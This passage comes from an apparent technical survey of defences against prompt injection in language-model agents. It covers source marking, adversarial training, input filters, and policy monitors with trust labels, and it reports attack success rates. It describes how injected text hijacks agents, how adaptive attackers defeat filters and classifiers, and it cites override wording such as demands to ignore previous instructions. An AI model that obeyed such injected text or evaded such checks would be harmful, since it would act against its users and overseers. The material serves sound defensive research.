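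Experiments have found violations in particular models. Pant and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which adding meaningless strings to harmful requests made several models comply instead of refusing. They also offer a proposition to connect internal differences with behaviour. According to this proposition, if re-encoding a text changes a vector that matters for a decision, then almost all such changes also change the action probabilities. "Almost all" here allows exceptions on any set of measure zero. The texts that anyone could write form a countable set, which has measure zero, so the proposition could hold even if no real text changed the probabilities. Even where the probabilities change, the change may be too small to alter a decision.

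The provenance claim has a different weakness. The overlap is certain for raw embeddings, since "the" and "send" occur in every kind of text. But decisions depend on vectors further up the network, which also reflect position and context. Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too, because otherwise, they reason, the model could not process both kinds of text in one space. However, a single coordinate that recorded the text's origin would make the two distributions disjoint and reduce the error to zero, while leaving thousands of other coordinates for shared processing.

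They are inconsistent about possible remedies. They write that even perfect knowledge of provenance from position "does not imply non-interference", because untrusted text still enters the attention sum and so could affect privileged decisions. Yet they credit the architecture that Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues introduced in *ASIDE* (2025), which gives data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens, with "exactly the non-forgeable, architecture-level separation our result requires". ASIDE changes only the embeddings. Untrusted text still enters the same attention sum, and the model still learns from finitely many examples what to do with it. By their own reasoning, ASIDE marks which tokens are data but does not prevent those tokens from affecting privileged decisions.

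Semantic-faithful control is also different from resistance to prompt injection. An agent that sent a greeting whenever a stranger asked for one, in any wording or encoding, would satisfy the property, because its behaviour would depend only on what the message meant. But an agent that never sent a greeting would violate it if a different spelling changed its probability of refusing by a millionth. Even a correct proof about this property would therefore not settle whether a model can resist prompt injection. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that passing a finite set of tests, however large, guarantees nothing about the next message.

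### What the measurements found

To support their assumptions, Pant and colleagues compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 messages from chat users, using the vocabularies of three open models. Between 62% and 82% of the tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the users' messages. The probability shared by the two token distributions (1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance) was between 0.52 and 0.55. The best possible guess about which source a single token came from, without context, would therefore be wrong about 26% of the time. However, a model sees tokens in context, and this is not really a comparison of instructions with data, because chat users' messages consist largely of requests.

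For the vectors in later layers, they measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy instead, using 300 texts of each kind in Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer. They take this to mean that the two kinds of text overlap at every layer. But this measure can be small even for distributions that do not overlap, so it cannot establish an overlap.

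Pant and colleagues also tried five known attack techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and an older Mistral model, both acting as a financial-services assistant. Both models refused all five times. The attacks changed the length and framing of the replies, which shows that untrusted text affects what the model writes. They concede that this does not violate their property, because both models still refused. They nevertheless conclude that training had only patched the models' behaviour on top of an identical internal geometry, although they report measurements of internal vectors only for Llama.

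The SEP benchmark ("Should it be Executed or Processed?") tests separation more directly. Each of its 9,160 items combines a task, a passage of data and an unrelated, harmless instruction called a probe. The tester tries the probe both among the instructions, where the model should carry it out, and in the data, where it should not. The separation score is the share of probes that the model does not carry out in the data, counting only those that it carries out among the instructions.

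Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, measured a score of 24.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with no added defence. The model carried out 71.7% of the probes in the data. Penman first had to correct the benchmark's automatic grader, which searches the reply for a telltale word and sometimes matched it inside an unrelated word.

### Marking where text came from

Defences built into the model can aim to tell it where each piece of text came from, train it to ignore instructions from the wrong source, or prevent text from that source from influencing an action. The first is the easiest, and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

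In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare a language model that receives instructions and data through one channel to early payphones, which sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right tone, and people used it to make free calls until the phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. StruQ likewise takes the prompt and the data from the application as two separate inputs.

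A program in front of the model then joins the two inputs into one sequence, with reserved tokens between the parts. These tokens have no other use, and a filter deletes anything in the data that would produce them. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one marker can join the two halves of another. StruQ's filter keeps its reserved tokens out of the data this way, and Penman notes that the software around current chat models also keeps such tokens out. Pant and colleagues call such markers forgeable because they belong to the model's vocabulary, which is true of delimiters made of ordinary text but not of these filtered tokens. However, the channels are separate only up to the model's input. Inside the model, a marker is one token at a boundary, and a word has the same embedding on either side of it, so the model has to keep track of which side each word is on.

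ASIDE marks every token individually. It leaves the vector of an instruction token as it is and rotates the vector of a data token by 90 degrees, which takes no more than swapping neighbouring coordinates and changing some signs:

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$$

Each token now has two vectors at right angles, one for each role. The rotation is fixed and adds nothing for the model to learn. The application labels the text, so an attacker cannot prevent the rotation. Zverev and colleagues then trained six open models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no attacks included.

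To see whether the mark survives inside the network, they trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens by their vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, the classifier was right every time from the embeddings onwards, and it remained more accurate in later layers than with any of the alternatives. In an ordinary model, the two kinds became easy to tell apart only after several layers. With an earlier scheme, which adds a learned offset to the vectors of data tokens, accuracy also started at 100% but fell to roughly the ordinary model's level.

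ASIDE raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, compared with the same models trained to rely on special tokens and an explanatory prompt. The improvement comes from the rotation. When Zverev and colleagues gave the probe instruction embeddings while leaving it in the data, the model carried out the probe almost twice as often.

Attacks remained more successful than these figures suggest. On a set of injections that the StruQ researchers devised, the average success rate across the six models fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which the classifier made no mistakes at the start, it fell only from 43.3% to 41.3%. That model still followed injected instructions about as often as before, even though the classifier could identify where the text came from. Zverev and colleagues used existing collections of attacks, each in a single exchange, so their results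 don't show what an attacker who knew about the rotation could achieve.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ combines its markers with training meant to make the model act on them. Half of the training examples are ordinary. In the other half, any example with a data part has a second instruction in the data, sometimes surrounded by imitation delimiters, and the correct answer responds only to the instruction in the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested the method on two open models from 2023, using attacks of increasing strength.

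| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Text that another language model refined | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised with access to the model's weights | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

In one of the hand-written attacks, the researchers tried to get around their own filter with delimiters that closely resembled the real ones. It worked at most 1% of the time. The defence had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. The share that a judge preferred to a reference model's answers went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral. Chen and colleagues suggest that the optimised attacks succeeded more often because they fit the injected text to the task at hand, whereas the injections in the training data were unrelated to it.

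*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model to prefer responses that answer the real instruction over responses that obey an injection. Each training example contains an input with an injection and one response of each kind. This training brought the success rate of the optimised attacks that had beaten StruQ close to zero. In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues attacked StruQ and SecAlign with full access to the models' weights and reached success rates of up to 80%.

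A stranger who sends an email rarely has that access, but SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign, has also failed against persistent attackers who could only send text and observe the replies. Meta-SecAlign uses an improved version of the recipe. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, applied this version to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and tested it on the AgentDojo benchmark. Fixed attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time, down from 26.9% without a defence. They then allowed an automated attacker up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases. It succeeded in 63 of them, compared with 65 for the undefended model.

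The SecPO researchers trace part of the failure to the formula that Meta-SecAlign minimises in training. Both that formula and their own have the form

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the model in training gives the desirable response to an input containing an injection, divided by the probability that it gives the undesirable one. The same ratio for the original, undefended model is $r_0$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The value falls as the model in training favours the desirable response more strongly than the original did.

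The two recipes differ only in the input used to calculate $r_0$, the baseline for evaluating the new model. Meta-SecAlign uses the input with the injection, and SecPO uses the same input without it. Suppose the original model, given the injection, is nine times more likely to follow it than to answer the user. Under Meta-SecAlign, a new model with no preference either way is already a ninefold improvement, so training pushes it less to improve further. If the original model favours the right answer by a thousand to one without the injection, the same new model is still far below the baseline under SecPO, so training pushes it harder to improve.

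SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, another language model tried up to 240 versions of the injection against the model being trained, and the training used the most effective one. This took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors for Llama 3.1 8B, and the resulting examples could also be used to train the larger Qwen model.

In the AgentDojo test with 800 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 7 of the 80 cases. In a separate test on SEP tasks, the attack success rate was 93.7% with Meta-SecAlign's recipe, 60.9% with the stronger training attacks alone, and 13.3% when the new formula was added. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks stayed at about 89%.

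Chen and colleagues also examined the attacks that still worked, which numbered 140 in a larger benchmark of 1,838 cases. In 75 of these 140, the agent completed the user's task too. The injected text often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a project's documentation stated that the tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran an additional program, and the agent did so while making the repair the user had asked for.

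Chen and colleagues do not think prompt injection is solved. They switched off the larger model's step-by-step reasoning in their main tests, and they assume that the application always knows which text is untrusted. They also distinguish between ignoring injected text and treating it as data. SecPO aims for a model that answers as if the injection were not there. In the inbox example, this would keep the agent from sending the greeting, but the agent may also leave the stranger's request for one out of its summary, which a good summary should mention.

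Penman directly compares a defence called semantic overlays to the NX bit. The software that runs the model marks a span of text, and small added networks adjust the vectors at the marked positions. These networks sit at the input of every layer except the first, and the model's own weights stay unchanged. Penman trained the networks to make the model reply as the unmodified version would if the marked text contained no injection.

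With the overlay, the separation score of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 24.3% to 98.8%, and the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo fell from 12.8% to zero. The model could still read the marked text and quoted all 500 test passages exactly. Training the model's own weights on the same examples gave a similar separation score, but the model then carried out only 64% to 80% of the probes placed in its instructions, compared with 93% with the overlay.

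Adaptive attacks also did better against the overlay. When another language model rewrote the injections in response to it, 10.8% succeeded, compared with 97% without the overlay. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 test items, and on 14% after Penman trained the overlay against such attacks.

The mark is like the NX bit in that no text an attacker writes can create or remove it, but it is enforced differently. A processor will not run a marked region of memory, whatever it contains, whereas the model's response to the mark depends on internal states that the attacker's text has helped to shape, as Penman acknowledges.

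### Keeping data from influencing an action

A more drastic approach is to restrict attention itself. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give each token a "ring" number according to its source. Ring 0 is for the operator, ring 1 for the model's own output, ring 2 for the user and other trusted content, and ring 3 for untrusted text. Before the model turns its attention scores into weights, it adds a number that depends on the two rings involved:

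$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

The first term is the ordinary score, which measures how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. The second comes from a small table, $B$, indexed by the rings $r_i$ and $r_j$. Its entries start at zero, except those for ring 1 or 2 tokens attending to a stranger's tokens in ring 3, which start at a large negative number. The weights grow exponentially with the scores, so an entry of −10 would make the weight of a stranger's token about 22,000 times smaller relative to the others. The weight would be exactly zero only if the architecture blocked attention to that token.

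Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B against two kinds of attack that use the model's weights. The defence cut the success rates from 50.7% to 1.4% and from 48.4% to 1.6%. Nearly all of the protection comes from the table of attention penalties. As with ASIDE, the labels had little effect on their own. When the researchers set the penalties to zero and kept the ring labels, attacks on the SEP tasks succeeded 72.0% of the time, more than twice the original model's rate.

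These results depend on labels that favour the defence. In the injection examples that Zhang and colleagues used for training, and in the held-out test set from the same source, only the injected sentences are in ring 3, while the surrounding passage is in ring 2 with the trusted content. An application that could pick out the injected sentences could delete them and would not need the defence. In a real inbox, a stranger's entire message belongs in ring 3, where the model can hardly attend to it, so an agent could not summarise it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate content in ring 3 as thoroughly as an injection. They test ordinary usefulness with open-ended requests to a chat model, which doesn't measure how much this suppression would impair an agent that works with documents.

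Many tasks require untrusted text to influence what the agent does. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks an agent to look up the rating of running shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, to buy a different pair for no more than $100. The shop's page gives a rating of 3.2, so the agent, running on the SecPO model, finds a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49 and orders it. Text from an outside source determined the next tool call, as the user wanted, and blocking that influence would have made the task impossible.

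This purchase differs from a hijacked one in having the user's permission, which the model cannot infer from where the text came from. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to train a model to follow an instruction in untrusted text only when it is consistent with the user's request. They also expect attackers to rely more on false information, such as an invented bug report that leads an agent to install a particular package. A seller could steer the purchase in the same way by inflating a shoe's rating, without writing any instruction for the model to ignore.

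## Checking the prompt before the model reads it

Training a model to separate instructions from data requires access to its weights. Developers who rent a commercial model do not have that access, but they can still inspect the text before the model reads it. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for this purpose, PCFI, named after CFI. PCFI records where each part of a request came from, but it decides what to block by searching for particular phrases.

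### Four segments and three stages

PCFI runs in a gateway, a program between the application and the model. The gateway treats each request as a sequence of segments:

$$P = S \,\|\, D \,\|\, U \,\|\, R$$

Segment $S$ holds the system's general rules, such as what to keep confidential. $D$ holds the developer's instructions for the application, $U$ the user's message and $R$ any retrieved documents. Each segment carries its text, a role, a priority and a provenance label. The priority order is $S > D > U > R$, and a lower-priority segment may add content to the task but must not override a higher-priority one. Alam and colleagues assume that an attacker can write anything in $U$ and influence $R$, but cannot alter the gateway, the model or the system's rules.

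Each request goes through three stages:

1. Lexical screening searches the user and retrieved segments for suspicious wording, such as a demand to ignore previous instructions. It produces a risk score and a list of matches, but cannot block a request by itself.
2. Role-switch detection looks for text in a lower segment that imitates a higher one, for example by starting with a "system" tag.
3. Policy rules search the lower segments for forbidden patterns.

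The gateway then allows, sanitises or blocks the request. It forwards an allowed request unchanged, and removes the imitation role markers from a sanitised one before forwarding the rest. If it blocks the request, the application gets a rejection and the model never receives the text.

The third stage blocks a request if

$$\exists f \in \mathcal{F} \text{ such that } f \subseteq x, \quad x \in \{U, R\}$$

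where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of forbidden patterns, provided that the request also contains an $S$ or $D$ segment. Nearly every application has one, so the condition rarely matters. The rule doesn't compare the user's text with what the system's instructions actually require. It also treats $U$ and $R$ alike and searches neither $S$ nor $D$, so the four priorities amount to two classes, text that the filter searches and text that it does not. One of the published patterns covers requests to answer in natural language instead of the set format, which an ordinary user might well make.

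### A test without a model

Alam and colleagues wrote 150 test requests, 50 harmless and 100 containing attacks. Some attacks were in the user's message, and others were in retrieved documents beneath an innocent question. PCFI intercepted every attack and let every harmless request through. The median delay was 0.04 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 0.14 milliseconds for 99% of requests.

These figures measure interception at the gateway, not how a model would have responded. Without PCFI, 100% of the attacks "pass through" because nothing stops them, but a model might have ignored many of them. An attack also counts as intercepted if PCFI only sanitised it, even though the rest of its text still goes to the model.

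The sample is also small. Even if the 50 harmless requests had been selected at random from real traffic, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6% despite the test producing none. They were not random, since the same team wrote the rules and the requests. The example attack that Alam and colleagues print uses wording that also appears in their description of what the first stage looks for. They caution that intercepting every attack in this test does not guarantee robustness, and that attacks worded differently may get past the patterns.

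Their example also shows a drawback of blocking. The user asks for an explanation of the policies in two documents, one of which contains an injected command. According to the test's notes, the model should refuse the command and tell the user about it. If the gateway blocks the request, the user gets neither the warning nor the explanation. If a mail assistant were built this way, any stranger could stop it from summarising the inbox by sending an email that contains a forbidden phrase.

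### Comparison with CFI

Alam and colleagues write that the connection with CFI should be understood as "inspiration rather than as a direct theoretical transfer". A comparison of the parts supports this view.

| Part | CFI | PCFI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Lists permitted transfers; all others fail | Lists forbidden phrases; all other text passes |
| Label | Marks a legitimate destination | Marks the source of a segment |
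| Time of the check | Before each computed transfer | Once per request, before the model reads it |
| Response to a violation | The program stops | The gateway rejects the request or removes role markers |
| Evidence | A proof for every program that passes the verifier | A test on 150 requests |

The source labels resemble the identifiers in some CFI designs. *Branch Landing* (2026), a scheme for RISC-V processors, assigns an identifier to each source of an indirect jump and stores at each landing point which sources may jump there. A jump from any other source is illegitimate. PCFI, by contrast, uses the label only to decide whether to search a segment for forbidden phrases. A retrieved document that contains none still reaches the model in the same channel as the system prompt.

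PCFI also doesn't check any transfer of control, because it finishes before the model chooses a tool call. The stranger's request for a greeting doesn't mention earlier instructions or imitate a system message, so it passes all three stages. If the model then sends the greeting, PCFI can't stop it.

Adding a pattern for greetings would not help much, because the stranger could reword the request in infinitely many ways. David C warns developers against blocking known phrases for this reason. An attacker can't get around CFI this way, because it checks whether the destination carries the expected label, however the attacker arrived at the address.

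CFI also requires its identifiers to occur nowhere else in code memory, whereas PCFI's forbidden phrases occur in plenty of harmless text, such as newsletters that explain prompt injection.

### False alarms and missed attacks

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how often a simple rule-based detector, which searched for much the same signs as PCFI, missed attacks and raised false alarms. On an ordinary test set, the detector raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of the attacks. It also flagged 22.9% of a set of 1,472 harmless requests that discussed security or otherwise resembled attacks.

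Rules do better against attacks that use the expected wording. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested the rules of an open-source filter, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections not used to design it. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions. They caught 35% to 45% of the attacks that were in outside content and lacked such wording, as the request for a greeting does.

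Most recent detectors are classifiers, models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Shire and Kim trained three. The best scored 0.988 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless requests, but 31% of harmless requests selected from public collections for touching on security, system prompts and similar topics.

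Making the detector less sensitive did not solve this, because it assigned high confidence to its mistakes. No setting brought false alarms on these requests below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. Training on more harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on texts written for the benchmark, but not on those from public collections. Shire and Kim chose the texts to provoke errors, so the rates do not predict how often a detector would err in everyday use.

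Agents present a further difficulty because much of what they read arrives in structured formats. Shire and Kim took harmless texts from their difficult set and wrapped them like tool results, padded them like retrieved passages or gave them an official-looking opening. The best classifier then flagged 81% of the altered texts.

A detector can also behave very differently from one setting to another. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, caught 37% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's ordinary test set and flagged 15% of their difficult harmless texts. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests long documents, it flagged 95% of the harmless inputs when the task was to summarise email. When the task in the same benchmark was to review a scientific paper, three of the nine detectors tested flagged every harmless input and two missed every attack.

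The effect of a false alarm depends on how the application responds to it. *RAISED* (2026) describes a setup where Prompt Guard 2 screens each new tool result and the agent receives a short notice in place of any flagged result. If the mail agent fetches all the unread messages in one call, a single suspicious email would prevent it from reading any of them.

Some attacks contain nothing that distinguishes them from legitimate text. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) examined instructions hidden in software documentation, where readers expect to find instructions. Rule-based scanners raised too many alarms. Large language models used as classifiers raised few but missed most of the subtle cases, although the researchers gave them only a minimal prompt and expect a better one to catch more. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that input filters do not usually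 catch fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the ways people deceive each other. It compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, if an email claims that the user's employer has approved a data transfer, a filter can't verify the claim from the email alone.

### Attackers who know the filter

All of these tests used attacks that were fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The twelve included two input filters, Model Armor and Meta's PromptGuard, and Narisetty and colleagues list both among the defences with attack success rates above 90%. They add that an injection can also work on a language model used as a filter, because that model reads the same untrusted text.

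Munirathinam's results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. On one public collection, prompt-shield's rules had an F1 of 0.033. A new detector that also recognises reworded versions of known attacks raised the F1 to 0.378. But when Munirathinam tested the detector against an attacker who knew its design, the number of attacks it caught fell from 19 out of 20 to none.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a more general limit on filters. The filter must reject prompts that lead a model to produce harmful output and accept nearly all innocent ones. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick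 to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. The harmful prompt hides its real instruction in such a puzzle, which the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their proof required a contrived model. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but does not show that filters must fail for the models people use. It also does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, though such a filter would take about as much computation to run, and someone would have to make sure it was trustworthy.

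### What filters are good for

Defenders can quickly update a filter to block an attack they have already seen. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google can block a newly discovered attack by changing a configuration, for instance with a pattern that matches the attack's text, which is faster than retraining a classifier or a language model. Google then generates variants of the attack to train its slower defences, so the pattern only has to block the attack until those defences are ready.

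Phrase matching can also narrow a large search. In April 2026 Google described a scan for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Searching for popular phrases produced candidates, most of which were harmless, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google then used its language model, Gemini, to classify the intent of each candidate, and people checked the results.

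The injections that remained were mostly crude. Many were pranks or attempts to promote a business, although the malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The crudeness suggests that a simple filter would stop a good share of the injections agents encounter on the open web, but the scan could only find injections that used familiar phrases, so it was bound to miss subtler ones.

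Filters may also add some protection to a model that already resists most attacks, but published figures rarely isolate their contribution. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. Safeguards made less difference when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which leaves little for an extra filter to catch there.

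A set of different detectors can catch some attacks that a single detector misses. In Munirathinam's tests, one attack reduced a detector that analyses writing style from perfect detection to zero, but the full set caught all 20 attempts. The attack targeted only that detector, so the result does not show how the full set would perform against an attack designed to evade every detector.

A filter that misses the final version of an attack may still have flagged earlier drafts. David C advises developers to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. One part of prompt-shield uses these earlier attempts. In a test, ten suspicious messages from one source, each below the blocking threshold, made the filter stricter with that source, and it blocked a later message it would otherwise have let through. This works only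 if the attacker practises on the real system, but prompt-shield's code is public, so an attacker can practise on a private copy.

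## Limiting which actions an agent may take

A filter has to classify text before anyone knows what the model will do with it. A reference monitor instead checks each tool call the model requests and refuses any that its policy does not allow, regardless of what text led the model to request it. A monitor whose policy is derived only from the user's request, before the agent reads any untrusted text, is the closest counterpart of CFI that agents have.

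In the inbox example, the agent only needs to read the unread mail to summarise it, so the policy permits only the reading tool. The policy is in place before the untrusted input arrives, like the structure of a parameterised query. It doesn't make the model any harder to influence, so the stranger's message may still get the model to request that a greeting be sent, but the monitor refuses the request.

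### From checked jumps to checked tool calls

Narisetty and colleagues trace the reference monitor to a 1972 study by J. P. Anderson, which required that every access go through the monitor, that attackers be unable to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to verify. CFI meets all three requirements. An agent's monitor can meet them too, because it is ordinary software outside the model. The assumptions behind the CFI theorem also have counterparts in an agent system.

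| What CFI needs | Counterpart in an agent | When the counterpart fails |
|---|---|---|
| A graph fixed before the run | A plan or policy that depends only on trusted text | Untrusted text influences the policy |
| Code memory that the attacker cannot write to | A policy and monitor that the model cannot change | A model may update the policy |
| Data that the processor never runs | Tool results that the software treats only as values | The model reads the results and then chooses the next step |
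| Labels that occur nowhere else | Labels that the software keeps apart from the text, so no email can contain one | Someone labels a stranger's text as trusted |
| A check that nothing can bypass | A monitor on every route to a tool | A tool has another route |

Language models could not satisfy the assumption about data on their own, but a developer can satisfy it outside the model by having ordinary software carry out a finished plan. That software takes each step from the plan and never from the contents of an email.

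Like a control-flow graph, a policy can be coarse or precise. Tool Filter, a coarse defence, asks a model at the start which tools the request needs and removes the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these defences use. AgentDojo pairs 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments with attackers' goals. Automatic checks record whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Tool Filter reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to 20. It cannot help when the attacker needs the same tool as the user, because it either removes a tool or permits every use of it.

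### Plans fixed in advance

A complete plan is more precise, since it also fixes the order of the calls. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a system that works in three stages:

1. A language model called the planner reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the whole plan in a small special-purpose language.
2. A checker examines the plan before any tool runs, and ends the task if it finds a violation.
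3. An interpreter carries out the plan. It cannot add, remove or reorder steps, and the planner never sees the results.

For the inbox, the plan would be to fetch the unread mail, pass it to a separate model with no tools, and show the user that model's summary. The stranger's message can distort the summary but cannot add a step that sends mail.

The planner gets only one attempt, because if it could see why the checker had rejected a plan, it could keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passed. SPA also stores results for later requests. The planner sees a description of each stored result but not its contents, so text that arrived during one request cannot influence the plan for a later one.

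CaMeL also runs a plan through a deterministic interpreter, and it labels each value with its source and permitted readers. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded.

A fixed plan protects the sequence of steps but not the data that passes between them, as *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) points out. An attacker may therefore still be able to choose a value that a permitted step uses, such as the recipient of a payment.

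### Labels for trusted and untrusted text

Many agents decide what to do after reading each result instead of planning everything ahead, so a monitor has to work out whether untrusted text could have influenced the decision. Integrity labels record this. The idea goes back to a 1977 model by K. J. Biba, in which anyone who reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data and can no longer change anything above it.

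The simplest version has two labels, **T** for trusted and **U** for untrusted. They form a lattice, an ordered set with a rule for combining any two members. The order is $\mathbf{T} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{U}$, which means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. The rule for combining labels is called the join:

$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{T} = \mathbf{T}, \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}, \qquad \mathbf{U} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

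One untrusted ingredient is thus enough to make the whole mixture untrusted. An agent can apply the rule in four steps:

1. Label each input when it arrives, according to its source.
2. Give the model's context (everything it has read so far) the join of all those labels.
3. Give whatever the model produces the label of its context, since nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced it.
4. Before a consequential tool call, refuse the call unless its label is **T**.

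If $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call tool $f$, and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels of the arguments, the strictest form of the last step is

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \mathbf{T}$$

Applied to the inbox, the steps give the following result.

| Event | Label of the context | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt and the user's request arrive | **T** | Nothing |
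| The model requests the unread mail | **T** | Permits the call |
| The mail arrives, including the stranger's message | **U** | Nothing |
| The model requests that a greeting go to the stranger | **U** | Refuses the call |
| The model shows the user a summary | **U** | Permits it, because a reply to the user does not count as consequential |

The monitor does not need to find the stranger's request in the mail, because it would refuse to send the greeting even if every message were harmless. The method's main drawback is that it also refuses calls the user wants. If the user asks the agent to summarise the mail and send the summary to a colleague, the context is already **U** when the model requests the sending tool, so the monitor refuses the call.

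Confidentiality labels work in a similar way. Each piece of data carries the set of people who may read it, and when pieces are combined, only people in every set may read the result. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a text made from both. A monitor that enforces these labels blocks the model from sending data to anyone outside the set, which limits the damage even when an attacker has redirected the model.

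### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, permits the summary for the colleague by keeping the planner's context clean. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The task then goes as follows:

1. The planner requests the unread mail. FIDES stores the untrusted parts and returns a name for them.
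2. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever that name refers to. FIDES stores the summary under another name and labels it **U**.
3. The planner requests a message to the colleague, with the name of the summary as its text.
4. FIDES inserts the summary and checks the call. The decision to send and the choice of recipient are both **T**. The text is **U**, which the policy allows for the body of a message.

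The stranger's message reaches only the isolated model, so it can make that model's summary false or empty but cannot make the planner send anything else. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the text to be trusted too, which would again rule out the task.

The planner sometimes has to learn something from the mail, such as whether it contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer. The stranger can still make the answer false, but cannot fit an instruction into a single bit.

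On AgentDojo, none of the attacks that Costa and colleagues counted as real succeeded against FIDES or against a basic agent with the same label checks. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text in variables recovers some of the usefulness that the checks take away. The table shows the share of tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

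| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the checks reduced the basic agent's task completion from 84% to 42%, while FIDES completed 50%. Travel is the exception to FIDES's advantage because the policy lets many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks. The basic agent could use these tools freely, whereas FIDES did worse because GPT-4o tended to mix up variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

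The count of zero successful attacks needs two qualifications. First, AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real operator has no such list of attacks. Second, they excluded some cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks. In some of these, the monitor had blocked the call. In others, the attack only altered text, or the policy permitted the action, as it did for Slack messages that had no links and leaked nothing confidential, which could include a greeting to a stranger.

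### Labels in the command shell

Label checks depend on knowing what a tool call will do. This is easy for a tool that sends mail but hard for a shell, the program through which coding agents run typed commands. One short command can download a script from the web and run it, and the script can then change any file it can reach. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Flowsh, which monitors what a command does instead of predicting it.

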